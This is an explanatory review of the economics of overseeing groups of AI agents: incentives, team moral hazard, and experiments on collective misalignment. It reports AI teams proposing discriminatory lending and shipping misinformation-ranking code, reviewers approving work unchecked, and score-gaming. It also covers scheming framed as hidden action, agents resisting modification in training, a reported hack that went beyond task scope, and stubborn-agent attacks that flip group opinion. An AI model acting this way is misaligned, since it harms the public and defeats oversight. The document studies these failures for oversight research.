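# Societal oversight of groups of AI systems: incentives, contracts, audits and sanctions

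## What it means to oversee a group of AI systems

Societal oversight of groups of AI systems means that one body steers many AI systems at once and answers for all of them. The body may be a government regulator, an online marketplace where automated buyers and sellers trade, or a firm that runs a team of AI programs on one project. In this field, an agent is an AI system that chooses actions on someone's behalf, such as writing code or placing orders. A group is two or more agents whose actions affect one another or a shared result. No overseer can read everything a large group does, so overseers use rewards, rules, spot checks and penalties. These tools come mostly from economics, because economists have long studied how owners can manage employees they cannot watch.

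### The principal-agent problem

A principal is the person or body that an agent acts for, and that sets the agent's rewards, rules and checks. Delegation helps the principal only if the agent has some freedom to use its own skill, knowledge or time. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that this freedom causes trouble when the principal and the agent have different goals. Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the problem of how the principal can keep the benefit of delegation and avoid the harm while seeing only part of what the agent does.

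*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the principal-agent problem with a goldmine. The owner can see how much gold the mine produces but not whether the miner works hard. A good outcome yields $2,000 of gold and a bad one $500. The probability of a good outcome is 2/3 if the miner works hard and 1/3 if the miner slacks. On a fixed wage the miner earns the same either way, so the miner slacks, the owner pays as little as possible, and the mine yields 1/3 × 2,000 + 2/3 × 500 = $1,000 on average. If the owner pays a bonus *b* only when the outcome is good, hard work raises the miner's expected pay by *b*/3. Hard work is then worthwhile for the miner if *b*/3 is at least *c*, the miner's cost of effort. A bonus of $100 is enough for any cost up to about $33, and it raises the owner's expected profit to 2/3 × 1,900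 + 1/3 × 500, or about $1,433.

With *c* at $33, an owner who could see the effort would pay $33 for hard work and keep about $1,467, slightly more than with the bonus. Agency loss is economists' term for the gap between the result the principal wants and the result it gets. The bonus cuts this loss from roughly $467 to roughly $33.

The miner's effort is a hidden action because the principal can see only some result of what the agent did. Economists call this problem moral hazard. The problem is called hidden information, or adverse selection, when the principal does not know the agent's abilities, aims or knowledge. The standard example is the used car market. Sellers who know their cars are defective keep quiet, so buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad offer only an average price, and owners of good cars then leave the market.

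The bonus scheme is a simple mechanism, a set of rules fixed in advance that turns agents' reports and actions into rewards, permissions or penalties. Rauba and colleagues write a mechanism as a pair (*x*, *m*), where *x* selects an outcome and *m* assigns payments. An agent of private type θ receives *u*(*x*, θ) + *m*, the value it places on the outcome plus its payment. The designer cannot choose the agent's action, so it can only choose the rules and predict the equilibrium, the pattern of behaviour in which no agent gains by changing its own behaviour alone. Slacking is the equilibrium under the fixed wage, and hard work is an equilibrium under the bonus.

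OpenAI's developer documentation describes a multi-agent service in which a lead agent creates sub-agents, gives each a task, waits for their results and writes the final answer. In one sample request, a user asks for three agents to review a software change, one for correctness, one for security and one for missing tests. Each sub-agent works in its own context, the text it has read and written so far. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a sub-agent returns only a summary of its work. If the security reviewer skims half the files and reports no problems, the lead agent receives the same summary as it would from a careful review of sound code.

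Hidden information arises here too, since the lead agent may not know how good the reviewer is at finding security flaws. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) build their theory on the idea that an agent can hide an ability by doing badly on a test but cannot fake an ability it lacks.

### The chain of delegation

The lead agent also works for a firm, which answers to a regulator, which acts on behalf of the public. Each party in the middle of this chain is a principal to the party below it and answers to the party above.

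| Link | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Prices, quality of service, accidents, whatever firms and regulators publish | Votes, purchases, complaints, lawsuits |
| A regulator | Firms' disclosures, results of tests and inspections | Rules, licences, fines, bans |
| A firm deploying agents | Instructions, records of the agents' activity, final results | Instructions, tools, permissions, choice of model; training too, if it develops the model |
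| A lead agent | The task, its sub-agents' status, their messages and summaries | The division of work, interruptions, the final answer |
| A sub-agent | Its own context and little else | Its own actions and what it reports |

The agents at the bottom of a chain of delegation see the work most clearly, but those at the top have the most authority over it. Rauba and colleagues give several reasons why the lead agent cannot simply read everything. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and it loses track of details in long texts. A sub-agent's choices also depend partly on its internal computation, which neither people nor other models can yet interpret reliably. And if checking the work takes a human longer than doing it, there is little point in delegating it. These problems get worse as the number of agents grows. OpenAI sets a default of three sub-agents active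 at a time, but it puts no fixed limit on how many a run may create in total or how many layers deep they may go.

A firm can control its AI systems more reliably than it can observe them. In Claude Code, the user chooses each sub-agent's tools and permissions, and a sub-agent defined by an organisation's administrators overrides one of the same name defined by a user. A regulator mostly has to work through the firm. Korinek and Balwit argue that regulators should increasingly set norms for the AI systems directly as well, because some operators ignore the norms that already bind them and some well-meaning ones do not fully control their own systems. Direct norms can also make old rules easier to enforce. For example, bias in lending is easier to test for when an algorithm makes all the decisions than when individual loan officers make them.

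### Whose goals?

People often call an AI system "aligned" without saying whose goals it should serve. Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The two differ because of externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them.

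Their main example is a recommendation system for a social network. Its operator, Mark, wants users to spend as much time on the site as possible. The system achieves this but also sharply increases political polarisation, and Mark changes nothing when he finds out. The system is directly aligned, because it does what Mark wants, but it is not socially aligned. In a variant, Mark is dismayed by the polarisation, and the failure is one of direct alignment because he gave the system too narrow a version of what he wanted. Since the software and its effects are identical in both versions, an inspector who looked only at the system could not tell which failure had occurred. The inspector would need to know, because the direct failure calls for better engineering, whereas the social one calls for giving Mark a reason to care about polarisation.

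An AI system can be socially aligned and still harm some people. For example, a firm whose AI system wins customers from a rival harms the rival, but society generally permits competition. Society also has no complete ranking of outcomes for an AI system to follow, because its members disagree and no voting rule reliably turns their disagreements into one consistent order. Korinek and Balwit therefore ask only that a system respect the rankings on which people generally agree. This standard is workable for a ban on discrimination but gives little guidance on contested questions.

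An agent has individual alignment if, when tested alone, it does what its specification or principal intends. A group has collective alignment if the combined result of its members' actions serves the goal set for the group. Individual alignment does not guarantee collective alignment, and neither guarantees social alignment. For example, a team of pricing agents could meet its owner's goal by keeping prices high for everyone else.

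### What counts as an incentive for an AI system

An incentive for a miner is money, but for an AI system the word covers at least four things, which work in different ways and are controlled by different parties.

A training reward is a score that a developer's training procedure gives to an agent's behaviour. The procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. It changes the agent itself and gives it nothing to keep or spend. Economists usually take a person's wants as given and arrange rewards around them, but training can modify an agent's wants, as the UK AI Security Institute's public research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* notes. Training rewards also cost nothing to hand out. The goldmine's owner has to weigh every dollar of bonus against profit, but Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards to AI agents as free and unlimited, which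 allows some mechanisms that no employer could afford.

A payoff stated inside a task is a promise in the agent's instructions or a score in a game, such as points, a donation or a place in the next round. It does not change the model, so it can work only through the agent's response to what it reads.

Permissions determine which actions an agent can take. Bergemann and colleagues treat a permission as a kind of reward schedule, which assigns a number to each action. A permission has only two values, 0 for actions the principal allows and minus infinity for actions it forbids. A principal can also reward agents that do well on tests by granting them wider permissions.

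Finally, overseers can use money, which the agent's owner pays or receives. A fine gives the owner a reason to retrain, restrict or withdraw the agent. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers giving agents legal personhood, with assets of their own that a court could seize. Whether losing those assets would change an agent's behaviour depends on how its developer built it.

Only the developer controls training rewards, unless it lets customers adjust the model or publishes it for anyone to modify. A platform cannot retrain its visitors' agents, but it decides what they may do on its site, what fees their owners pay and what scores the agents see. A regulator can impose fines and taxes and set the outer limits of what agents may do. Hadfield and Koh suggest that regulators could license agents for work in law or finance, much as they license people, or confine them to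 approved platforms. A regulator can influence training rewards only by giving orders to the developer.

### Whether AI systems have preferences

All of this assumes that AI systems have preferences that incentives can act on, and the evidence for that is mixed. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) offered 20 language models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, then had them start the version they chose. The models picked the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. More capable models showed a larger difference and made more consistent choices in general. It is hard to attribute the models' avoidance of tedious work to training, which often rewards them for doing it.

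Other tests found that models' choices shift with irrelevant details of the question. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) changed only the format of survey questions, such as the order of the answer scale, and every model's expressed preferences changed significantly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models chose coherently on the economic content of a question but were still influenced by features with no economic meaning.

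Bergemann and colleagues reply that one can use the theory without knowing what goes on inside an agent, just as an auctioneer can raise money without knowing how a bidder's brain works. They say "preference" can be shorthand for a stable pattern of choice, and an agent whose choices are coherent enough can be described as if it were maximising something. They also expect commercial pressure to make agents more coherent, since a trader with circular preferences is easy to exploit. They accept that measured preferences can depend on the prompt, so their results hold for a given set of instructions, which makes them less useful to an overseer whose agents all run under different instructions.

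The reply is sound but incomplete, because a model can choose coherently without responding to rewards. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as which policy to adopt or whose lives to save. A ranking fitted to each model's choices predicted its further choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then gave the models writing and translation tasks, framed as a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know which promise a model had read preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. Work done after a plain exhortation to do well won 76.8% of its comparisons.

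The models did worse work when success was tied to a harmful cause, so consequences had some effect on them. But they did not try harder for outcomes they "preferred". Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models of the time, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that those might differ. Until someone shows that they do, a payoff stated inside a task looks like the least dependable of the four incentives. Training rewards do not have this weakness, because they act on the model directly, and neither do permissions that software enforces.

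### How far the analogy holds

Rauba and colleagues' position paper argues for treating the oversight of AI agents as a principal-agent problem, but does not test any mechanism. It starts from the observation that sub-agents see things their principal does not, and that observing everything would take substantial resources. If agents can also have goals of their own, both conditions for a principal-agent problem are met, and withholding or distorting information can become an agent's best strategy. AI safety researchers call this behavior scheming and have named several varieties of it. Rauba and colleagues think these names are unnecessary because the varieties fit existing economic concepts. They classify "covert subversion", in which an agent secretly works against its principal, as hidden action, and "deferred subversion", in which an agent behaves well until people trust it, as hidden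 information about what kind of agent it is. Using these concepts would let overseers draw on remedies that economists have already studied, including screening, reputation, audits and contests.

They admit that the comparison with employment fits badly in one respect. An AI system does not sign a contract, so it is unclear what counts as before or after contracting. They suggest treating public release as the moment of contracting. They answer the objection that language models are not rational by arguing that rationality is a simplification even for people, and that it suits models better because developers train them to optimise. The premise about conflicting goals has weaker support. It rests largely on staged tests in which a model faced replacement or a clash of goals, and in most of that work the principal was a human rather than another model.

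The best reason for doubt also concerns this premise. Most people inherently dislike work, and employers have to take that as given. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents need not share this dislike. In principle, a developer can design the reward function so that the agent never shirks, which makes monitoring and contracts against shirking unnecessary. A conflict of interest would then be a design defect, and the overseer would do better to fix it than to build incentives around it. Other failures involve no conflict of interest. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who removes race from the data for his résumé-screening system but still gets biased decisions, because names and addresses carry the same information.

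Hadfield and Koh do not think it is easy to correct an agent's objectives. Specifying a reward for every circumstance is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, so even a developer cannot be sure what its agents are optimising. The aversion to tedium that Wang and colleagues measured appears to be a small example of a trait nobody intended. Retraining may also fail, because an agent that knows it is in training may act to avoid modification, as the UK AI Security Institute notes. Korinek and Balwit see a difference of degree between shaping what AI systems want and shaping what people want, since parents and managers also try to do the latter, and employers use incentives where they cannot.

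How serious the doubt is therefore depends on who is overseeing the agents. A developer that finds its agents cutting corners can try to train the habit out of them, but a regulator, a company that rents its models, or a marketplace that hosts other firms' agents cannot. These overseers are in much the same position as the owner of the goldmine.

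## Why well-behaved agents can form a badly behaved group

A group of agents can produce bad results even if none of them has a conflict of interest with their principal. Agents with a shared goal can divide a task in a way that leaves an important part of it neglected. They can also follow one another into a position that each would probably have rejected alone. Two experiments from 2026 produced these failures in language models.

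### One agent against an AI organization

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of agents running on the same model. They call a team an "AI organization" if its agents have different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal.

Each of the 12 tasks involves a conflict between a business goal and an ethical one. Ten tasks ask an AI consultancy for a business proposal, and each takes its theme from an enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% and mentions that its most profitable customers include low-income households and minority communities, who often refinance or pay late fees. This scenario draws on the case of Countrywide Financial, which paid $335 million to settle claims of discriminatory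 lending. In the organization, managers, specialists and interns email one another in rounds, and a communications director writes the proposal. The single agent gets a list of the same roles and simulates their discussion before writing.

In the other two tasks, a project manager agent divides the work of writing a program among coding agents, who approve one another's code. One program recommends 50 news articles from a collection in which false articles tend to attract more views. The other decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient costs eight times as much as discharging one.

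Shen and colleagues scored the software by running it on new data. The business score came from total views or average cost, and the ethics score from the share of misinformation recommended or of sepsis cases missed. Seven language models marked the proposals from 1 to 7. Their business criteria, such as originality and cost savings, came from consulting competitions. Their ethics criteria, which covered matters such as discrimination, cruelty and privacy, came from Claude's constitution, the principles that Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow. The ethics score therefore measures adherence to Anthropic's specification, and Shen and colleagues do not claim that it measures ethics more broadly.

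With Claude Opus 4.1, organizations scored higher on business and lower on ethics, on average, than single agents. In the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the 7-point ethics scale. Some of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, and refusals received the top ethics score. With all refusals removed, the gap was still 2.27 points.

Language models might also reward cautious wording, so Shen and colleagues had people rate 74 of the proposals. The raters did not know whether a single agent or an organization had written each proposal, and they were asked to judge what would happen if a company carried it out. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave the single agents' proposals an average of 0.72 and the organizations' proposals 0.38. The language models had given the same proposals 0.85 and 0.42. This is good evidence that the gap is real but weaker evidence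 of its size, because only one crowdworker rated each proposal.

### How a team loses a constraint

The transcripts suggest that one cause is the loss of ethical constraints when a task is split. A manager who hands out subtasks rarely copies every constraint into each of them, so an agent that sees only its subtask can't follow the constraints that were left out. In the consultancy, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs such as web searches or financial projections did not consider them. Single agents, which saw the whole problem, always discussed the ethics.

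In one extreme run of the news task, misinformation made up 20% of the single agent's recommendations and 88% of the team's. The single agent wrote a ranking formula that cut an article's score by up to 70% if it was likely to be false. In the team, one agent wrote documentation that gave minimising misinformation as a goal, but another wrote ranking code that moved articles up the list if they were likely to be false. Neither saw the other's work. The team's recommendations attracted 4.1 million views, compared with 2.7 million for the single agent's. This looks more like an engineering mistake than a decision to put profit before truth, and Shen and colleagues accept that failures of capability can cause failures of alignment.

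The other cause is that objections had little effect. In the consultancy, agents who raised ethical concerns often got no reply, and their colleagues left them out of later emails. The same happened to agents who refused to take part, so the communications director heard mostly from those who were willing. Some agents added caveats to a harmful plan instead of opposing it. In the bank scenario, one organization proposed targeting postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping detailed records to defend itself against regulators. The single agent refused the request and suggested fairer ways to make money.

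In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without checking whether it conflicted with their own. One coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked the agent in charge of ranking to approve it. The ranking agent had written a more balanced algorithm itself, but it approved the proposal without comment. The agents did their assigned jobs, so they were not free-riding, but none of those jobs included checking the work as a whole.

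Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and various lines of communication, and found that the organization's structure had only weak effects on the scores.

### Whether better models close the gap

Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with Opus 4.5, a newer model. The table gives the organization's score minus the single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
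|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |

The ethics gap between single agents and organizations nearly closed in two settings. In the news task it did not change, because the newer model made both more careful by the same amount.

OpenAI's models showed no general ethics gap between single agents and organizations. With GPT-4.1, single agents had low ethics scores, so the organizations had less room to score lower. With GPT-5-mini, the agents often failed to send or format their emails correctly, and the organizations were less effective than single agents. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own published specification, single agents did better than organizations in only some scenarios.

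The results for Opus 4.5 suggested that better training might solve the problem, but a follow-up study gives less reason for hope. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the two software tasks to five Claude models, comparing a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders. They made the two goals impossible to meet together, so the agents had to choose which to sacrifice. In the sepsis task, the program had to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Each treatment cost $4,000 and each discharge $500, which put the average cost at $1,445 a patient or more. The next table shows how many percentage points the team's safety score fell below the single agent's.

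| Model | Sepsis treatment | News recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 15 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 14 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | 12 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 17 |
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 3 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. A principal therefore cannot predict how a team will behave from the model's capability, from how the model behaves when working alone, or from the same team's results on a different task.

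Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it was harmful, or tried to fix it. Differences in these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but only 16% in the news task. Both figures are correlational, because the experimenters randomly assigned the type of team but not the behaviours.

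They also tried to fix the teams. Group chats and peer review did not work reliably, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap either. The best remedy was to have the project manager write a safety specification for everyone before dividing the work, and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, this brought all five models' teams back to about the level of a single agent. On the news task, it came close for every model except Opus 4.6, whose teams remained 8 points behind.

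The way a team is organized can therefore preserve a constraint or cause it to be lost. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) goes further and argues that a well-designed structure can get reliable results from unreliable agents, mainly by giving the agents that check the work access to different information from the agents that produce it. Delegation also had mixed effects in *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026), where passing harmful requests through a second agent made four of six models more likely to carry them out and two less likely.

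### Groups that follow the majority

The software teams failed partly because their members saw too little of one another's work. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a different failure arose because each agent saw every other agent's opinion.

De Marzo and colleagues had groups of agents, usually 50, choose between two opinions, such as "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels". They used nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. At each step, the program picked one agent at random, showed it a shuffled list of the other agents' current opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier steps and no instruction to agree.

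They describe the state of a group by a number *m*, the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone supports B. For almost every model and pair, the probability that an agent chose A fitted one rule:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1, so P rises from 0 to 1. The number β measures conformity. At β = 0 an agent chooses at random, and its choice depends more sharply on the majority as β grows. The number *h* measures the agent's bias, which is positive towards A, negative towards B, and zero if the agent has no preference.

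Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1. An agent that sees an evenly split group chooses A with probability ½(tanh 0.2 + 1), or about 60%. If 50 such agents start evenly split, the group drifts towards A until nearly everyone supports it. Now suppose 48 of the 50 support B. An agent that sees this majority chooses A with probability of only about 4%, so the few agents that switch to A soon switch back. The group stays with B although every member leans towards A. With these values, a group tends to get stuck with B if more than about 30 of its 50 members start there.

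A larger bias would free the group. The state of a large group is stable when the agents' choices reproduce, on average, the split that they see, which means that m = tanh[β(m + h)]. For small biases this equation has two stable solutions, one on each side. As the bias grows, the solution on the disfavoured side eventually disappears. De Marzo and colleagues derive the point at which this happens, for β greater than 1:

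|h| = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

At β = 2 this is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. A group of agents with a bias of 0.1 can therefore get stuck, but a group with a bias of 0.3 returns to the opinion it favours from any starting point.

With stronger conformity, even agents that strongly prefer A can get stuck on B. At β = 4, the limit on h rises to about 0.54. An agent with β = 4 and h = 0.5 chooses A 98% of the time when the group is evenly split, which would look like a firm commitment in most tests. But a group of 50 such agents can get stuck on B if about 44 of them start there.

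De Marzo and colleagues tested the formula on 20 pairs of opinions for each model, starting with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. It correctly separated the pairs on which groups stayed stuck from those on which they recovered. More than 60% of all pairs fell in the range where groups can get stuck for Google's Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. Gemma groups could get stuck when choosing between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", but they always returned to favouring renewable energy over fossil fuels.

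"Misaligned" here means only that a group supports the opinion opposite to its own usual lean, and for pairs such as cats and dogs no answer is wrong. The agents also saw only other agents' opinions, without arguments or evidence, and the models were small or ran with little or no reasoning. Conformity might matter less when an agent can check the facts for itself. However, larger models within a family tended to conform more, and agents in larger groups tended to show less bias, so scale may make the problem worse. Peer influence may also have played a part in a real incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that one of the OpenAI agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026 noted in its reasoning that the attack was outside its task's scope but that its peers were "doing it".

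### Why removing the disruptive agents is not enough

An attacker can push a group into a stuck state by adding agents that never change their minds, which De Marzo and colleagues call stubborn agents. The ordinary agents count the stubborn ones as part of the majority, and the group flips to the stubborn agents' side once the ratio of stubborn to ordinary agents passes a critical value.

In the example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, suppose that nearly all 50 agents support A when stubborn supporters of B arrive. De Marzo and colleagues' equations put the critical value at about 0.28, so 14 stubborn agents are not quite enough to switch the group to B, but 15 are. If a platform then removes all 15, the remaining agents still see a large majority for B, and each keeps choosing B because the others do. To restore the group, the platform has to break up that majority. Six stubborn supporters of A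 would be enough by the same equations, because they push in the direction of the agents' own bias.

If the bias were 0.3, the platform would only need to remove the intruders, because the ordinary agents would then drift back to A on their own. In the experiments, a group of 50 kept its new opinion on gender after 35 stubborn agents had come and gone, but a group facing 225 stubborn agents on renewable energy returned to its original view once they left. In some cases, stubborn agents numbering less than 10% of the group were enough to change its opinion. A small faction can also have the influence of a large one by posting more often, because agents respond to the opinions they see, not to how many agents hold them.

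Suspending the agents that caused a problem may not end it, and an inspector who later examined the remaining agents one at a time would find nothing unusual. To know whether the group has recovered, a principal has to look at how the group as a whole behaves now.

### Does alignment compose?

A property composes if a group has it whenever all of its members have it. Shen and colleagues conclude that alignment does not compose "by default". Großmann (2026) argues more generally in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that if a model's alignment is supposed to justify deploying it, that alignment has to persist when the model interacts with other aligned systems. If the group needs a separate test, the model's alignment did not guarantee the group's. The same problem arises when the group interacts with people, institutions and changing incentives, so someone has to establish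 alignment again at each level.

The claim that alignment does not compose could mean that good members do not guarantee a good group, which one clear counterexample is enough to show. It could also mean that good members usually form a bad group. The experiments do not support this stronger claim, since the gap nearly vanished for Opus 4.5 in two settings and did not generally appear for the GPT models.

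Großmann admits that none of these studies shows that its agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so it is open to dispute whether the experiments show well-behaved agents forming a badly behaved group. Opus 4.1 was not perfectly aligned, since its ethics score averaged 5.75 out of 7 when it wrote a consultancy proposal alone without refusing. De Marzo and colleagues' agents merely leaned towards one opinion. A defender of individual alignment can therefore say that groups magnify flaws their members already have, and that better agents would form better groups.

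However, a group can fail even if its members have no flaws to magnify. Suppose a principal sets a $1,000 limit on a project and gives the same instructions to two agents that cannot see each other's spending. Each judges that the project needs $600 of equipment and buys it. Either agent alone would have stayed within the limit, but together they spend $1,200. The principal would therefore have to test the agents as a group. This is true even if an aligned agent is defined as one that would have asked whether anyone else was spending from the same budget, because that definition includes good behaviour in groups, which no test of an agent alone could show.

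The weaker claim is therefore correct, but it is less damaging to alignment research than Großmann's title suggests. Engineers test parts separately and then test the assembled machine, and needing the second test doesn't make the first pointless. Großmann accepts that alignment remains an important way to control risk, but objects to treating it as a complete solution.

### What a principal has to measure

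A principal should compare the group's final result with that of a single agent on the same task. The principal should test the same group it will deploy, because small changes can alter the result. Bajaj, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*, found that changing only the order in which agents spoke could produce very different outcomes. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that collective bias does not change in proportion to the number of agents, so a test with 5 agents may be a poor guide to how a group of 50 will behave. A principal should also repeat the test and examine the worst runs as well as the average, as Srinivasan and colleagues did.

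The result alone does not explain a failure, so the principal also needs to know what happened to the constraint during the work. For a team, this means checking whether any agent tested the whole product, whether it noticed harm and whether anyone acted on what it found. A principal cannot rely on agents to report harm. In Srinivasan and colleagues' ordinary teams, at least one agent noticed the harm in only 27% of sepsis runs and 7% of news runs, averaged across the models. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) recommends checking whether evidence, uncertainty and legitimate disagreement survive a discussion among agents. Such a check could catch problems like the consultancy's unanswered emails.

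When the agents in a group can see one another's choices, a principal can estimate conformity and bias by showing one agent invented majorities of different sizes and recording what it chooses. The principal should then start every agent on the wrong opinion and see whether the group recovers. Starting from an even split can miss the danger, because the group may then move towards the opinion it prefers even if it could get stuck on the wrong one.

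These measurements suit groups whose agents have no separate interests. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such a team from a society, in which each agent pursues its own objective or its user's. Members of a society may also gain by working against the principal or the public, for example by colluding to keep prices high. Lee and colleagues suggest that platforms develop audits of whole groups for such cases. In these cases, the principal has to measure what each agent stands to gain as well as what the group does.

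## Rewards and contracts for a team

The principal of a group of agents often sees only their joint result, such as whether the finished program works, and has to base every agent's reward on that. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) showed that this can give each agent too little incentive to work hard, even when every agent would be better off if they all did.

### Free-riding

Suppose four agents work on a project. Each chooses an effort *e*, which costs it e²/2, and output is the sum of their efforts. An extra bit of effort always adds the same amount to output but costs more the harder the agent is already working, so the group gains from more effort only until each agent reaches e = 1. Output is then 4, total cost is 2, and the surplus (output minus cost) is 2.

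If the four agents share the output equally, each receives only a quarter of what it adds, so it chooses *e* to maximise e/4 − e²/2, which gives e = 0.25. Output falls to 1, the costs add up to 0.125, and the surplus is 0.875. Every agent would earn more if all four worked at full effort, but none gains by doing so alone. Economists call this free-riding. It gets worse in larger groups, because each of *n* agents works at 1/n, so total output stays at 1 however many join. A group of 100 would have a surplus of 0.995 out of a possible 50.

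No other way of dividing the output solves the problem. Border (2004) gives a full proof in *Moral hazard in teams*, and an example shows the main idea. An agent that cuts its effort from 1 to 0.9 saves 0.095 in costs and lowers output by 0.1, so its pay has to fall by at least 0.095 to deter the cut. The principal cannot tell who slacked, so the pay of all four agents has to fall by that much, or 0.38 in total. But output falls by only 0.1, so if the agents always share everything they produce, their pay cannot fall far enough.

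### Withholding the reward

Giving some of the output to someone outside the group can solve this problem. Holmstrom saw this as a new role for the principal, and as an advantage that firms with outside owners have over partnerships. Suppose the principal pays each agent 0.6 if output reaches 4 and nothing otherwise. When the other three work at full effort, the fourth earns 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 by also working at full effort and at most zero by doing less. Full effort is now an equilibrium, and the principal keeps 1.6.

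It is also an equilibrium for nobody to work. If the other three do nothing, an agent would have to produce all 4 units alone, at a cost of 8, to earn 0.6. Even one idle agent is enough to stop the group, because the other three would need an average effort of 4/3 to reach the target, and an effort of 4/3 costs 0.89, more than the reward. The principal therefore needs a way to assure each agent that the others are working.

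The scheme can also fail if luck affects output, since a group can then miss the target at full effort, and free-riding can return. Rasmusen (1987) showed in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams* that the scheme does not generally produce full effort from agents that dislike risk. The agents also have to trust the principal, who keeps 3.9 if they narrowly miss the target but only 1.6 if they hit it.

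A developer that trains its own agents can avoid much of this. Holmstrom's result concerns the division of a limited amount, whereas Bergemann and colleagues treat training rewards as free and unlimited. The developer can therefore give every agent the whole team's output as its reward. Each agent then maximises total output minus its own cost, so it chooses e = 1 whatever the others do. The rewards total 16 units for 4 units of output, which no employer could afford. In large groups, however, one agent's effort barely changes the shared score, so its effect is hard to detect during training.

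### Do language models free-ride?

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns Holmstrom's problem into a text game for two or more agents. Each agent must choose among options with stated values, one of which is secretly unsafe. Only another agent can find out which, by paying a fee *k* and giving up the chance to earn 0.35 on its own task. That agent can then post a warning.

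In one version, a script played the partner, and a check earned the pair a team reward of 1. The tested agent received a share α of this reward. Checking benefited the pair whenever *k* was below 0.65, but it benefited the agent only if α was greater than 0.35 + *k*. GPT-5.6 Sol followed this threshold almost exactly. It never checked when checking would reduce its score by 0.05, and always did when checking would raise it by 0.05. Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved nearly the same way. But Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the cases where checking reduced its score. It answered every question about the payoffs correctly, and in its stated reasons it sometimes put the other agent's safety ahead of its own score.

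The models behaved differently when real agents played both sides. If its partner checks, a self-interested agent should stop checking once the fee passes 0.15, while the pair as a whole breaks even at 0.30. Sol still checked 70% of the time at 0.30, so it free-rode less than the theory predicts. Fable 5 had almost stopped checking at 0.15. A principal therefore cannot assume that a model will free-ride, or that a model that cooperates in one setting will cooperate in another. The results also qualify Zhou and Ackerman's finding that models did not try harder for outcomes they preferred, because some models do respond to a payoff when it is the explicit score of the task.

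Rewarding only the joint result can also eliminate the wanted behaviour. Malenfant used a program that rewrote the models' instructions to raise their scores. Muse Spark 1.1's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while its rate of checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. In the standard game, the unsafe option always had the highest stated value, and the new instructions told the agents to pick the second highest. Team success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

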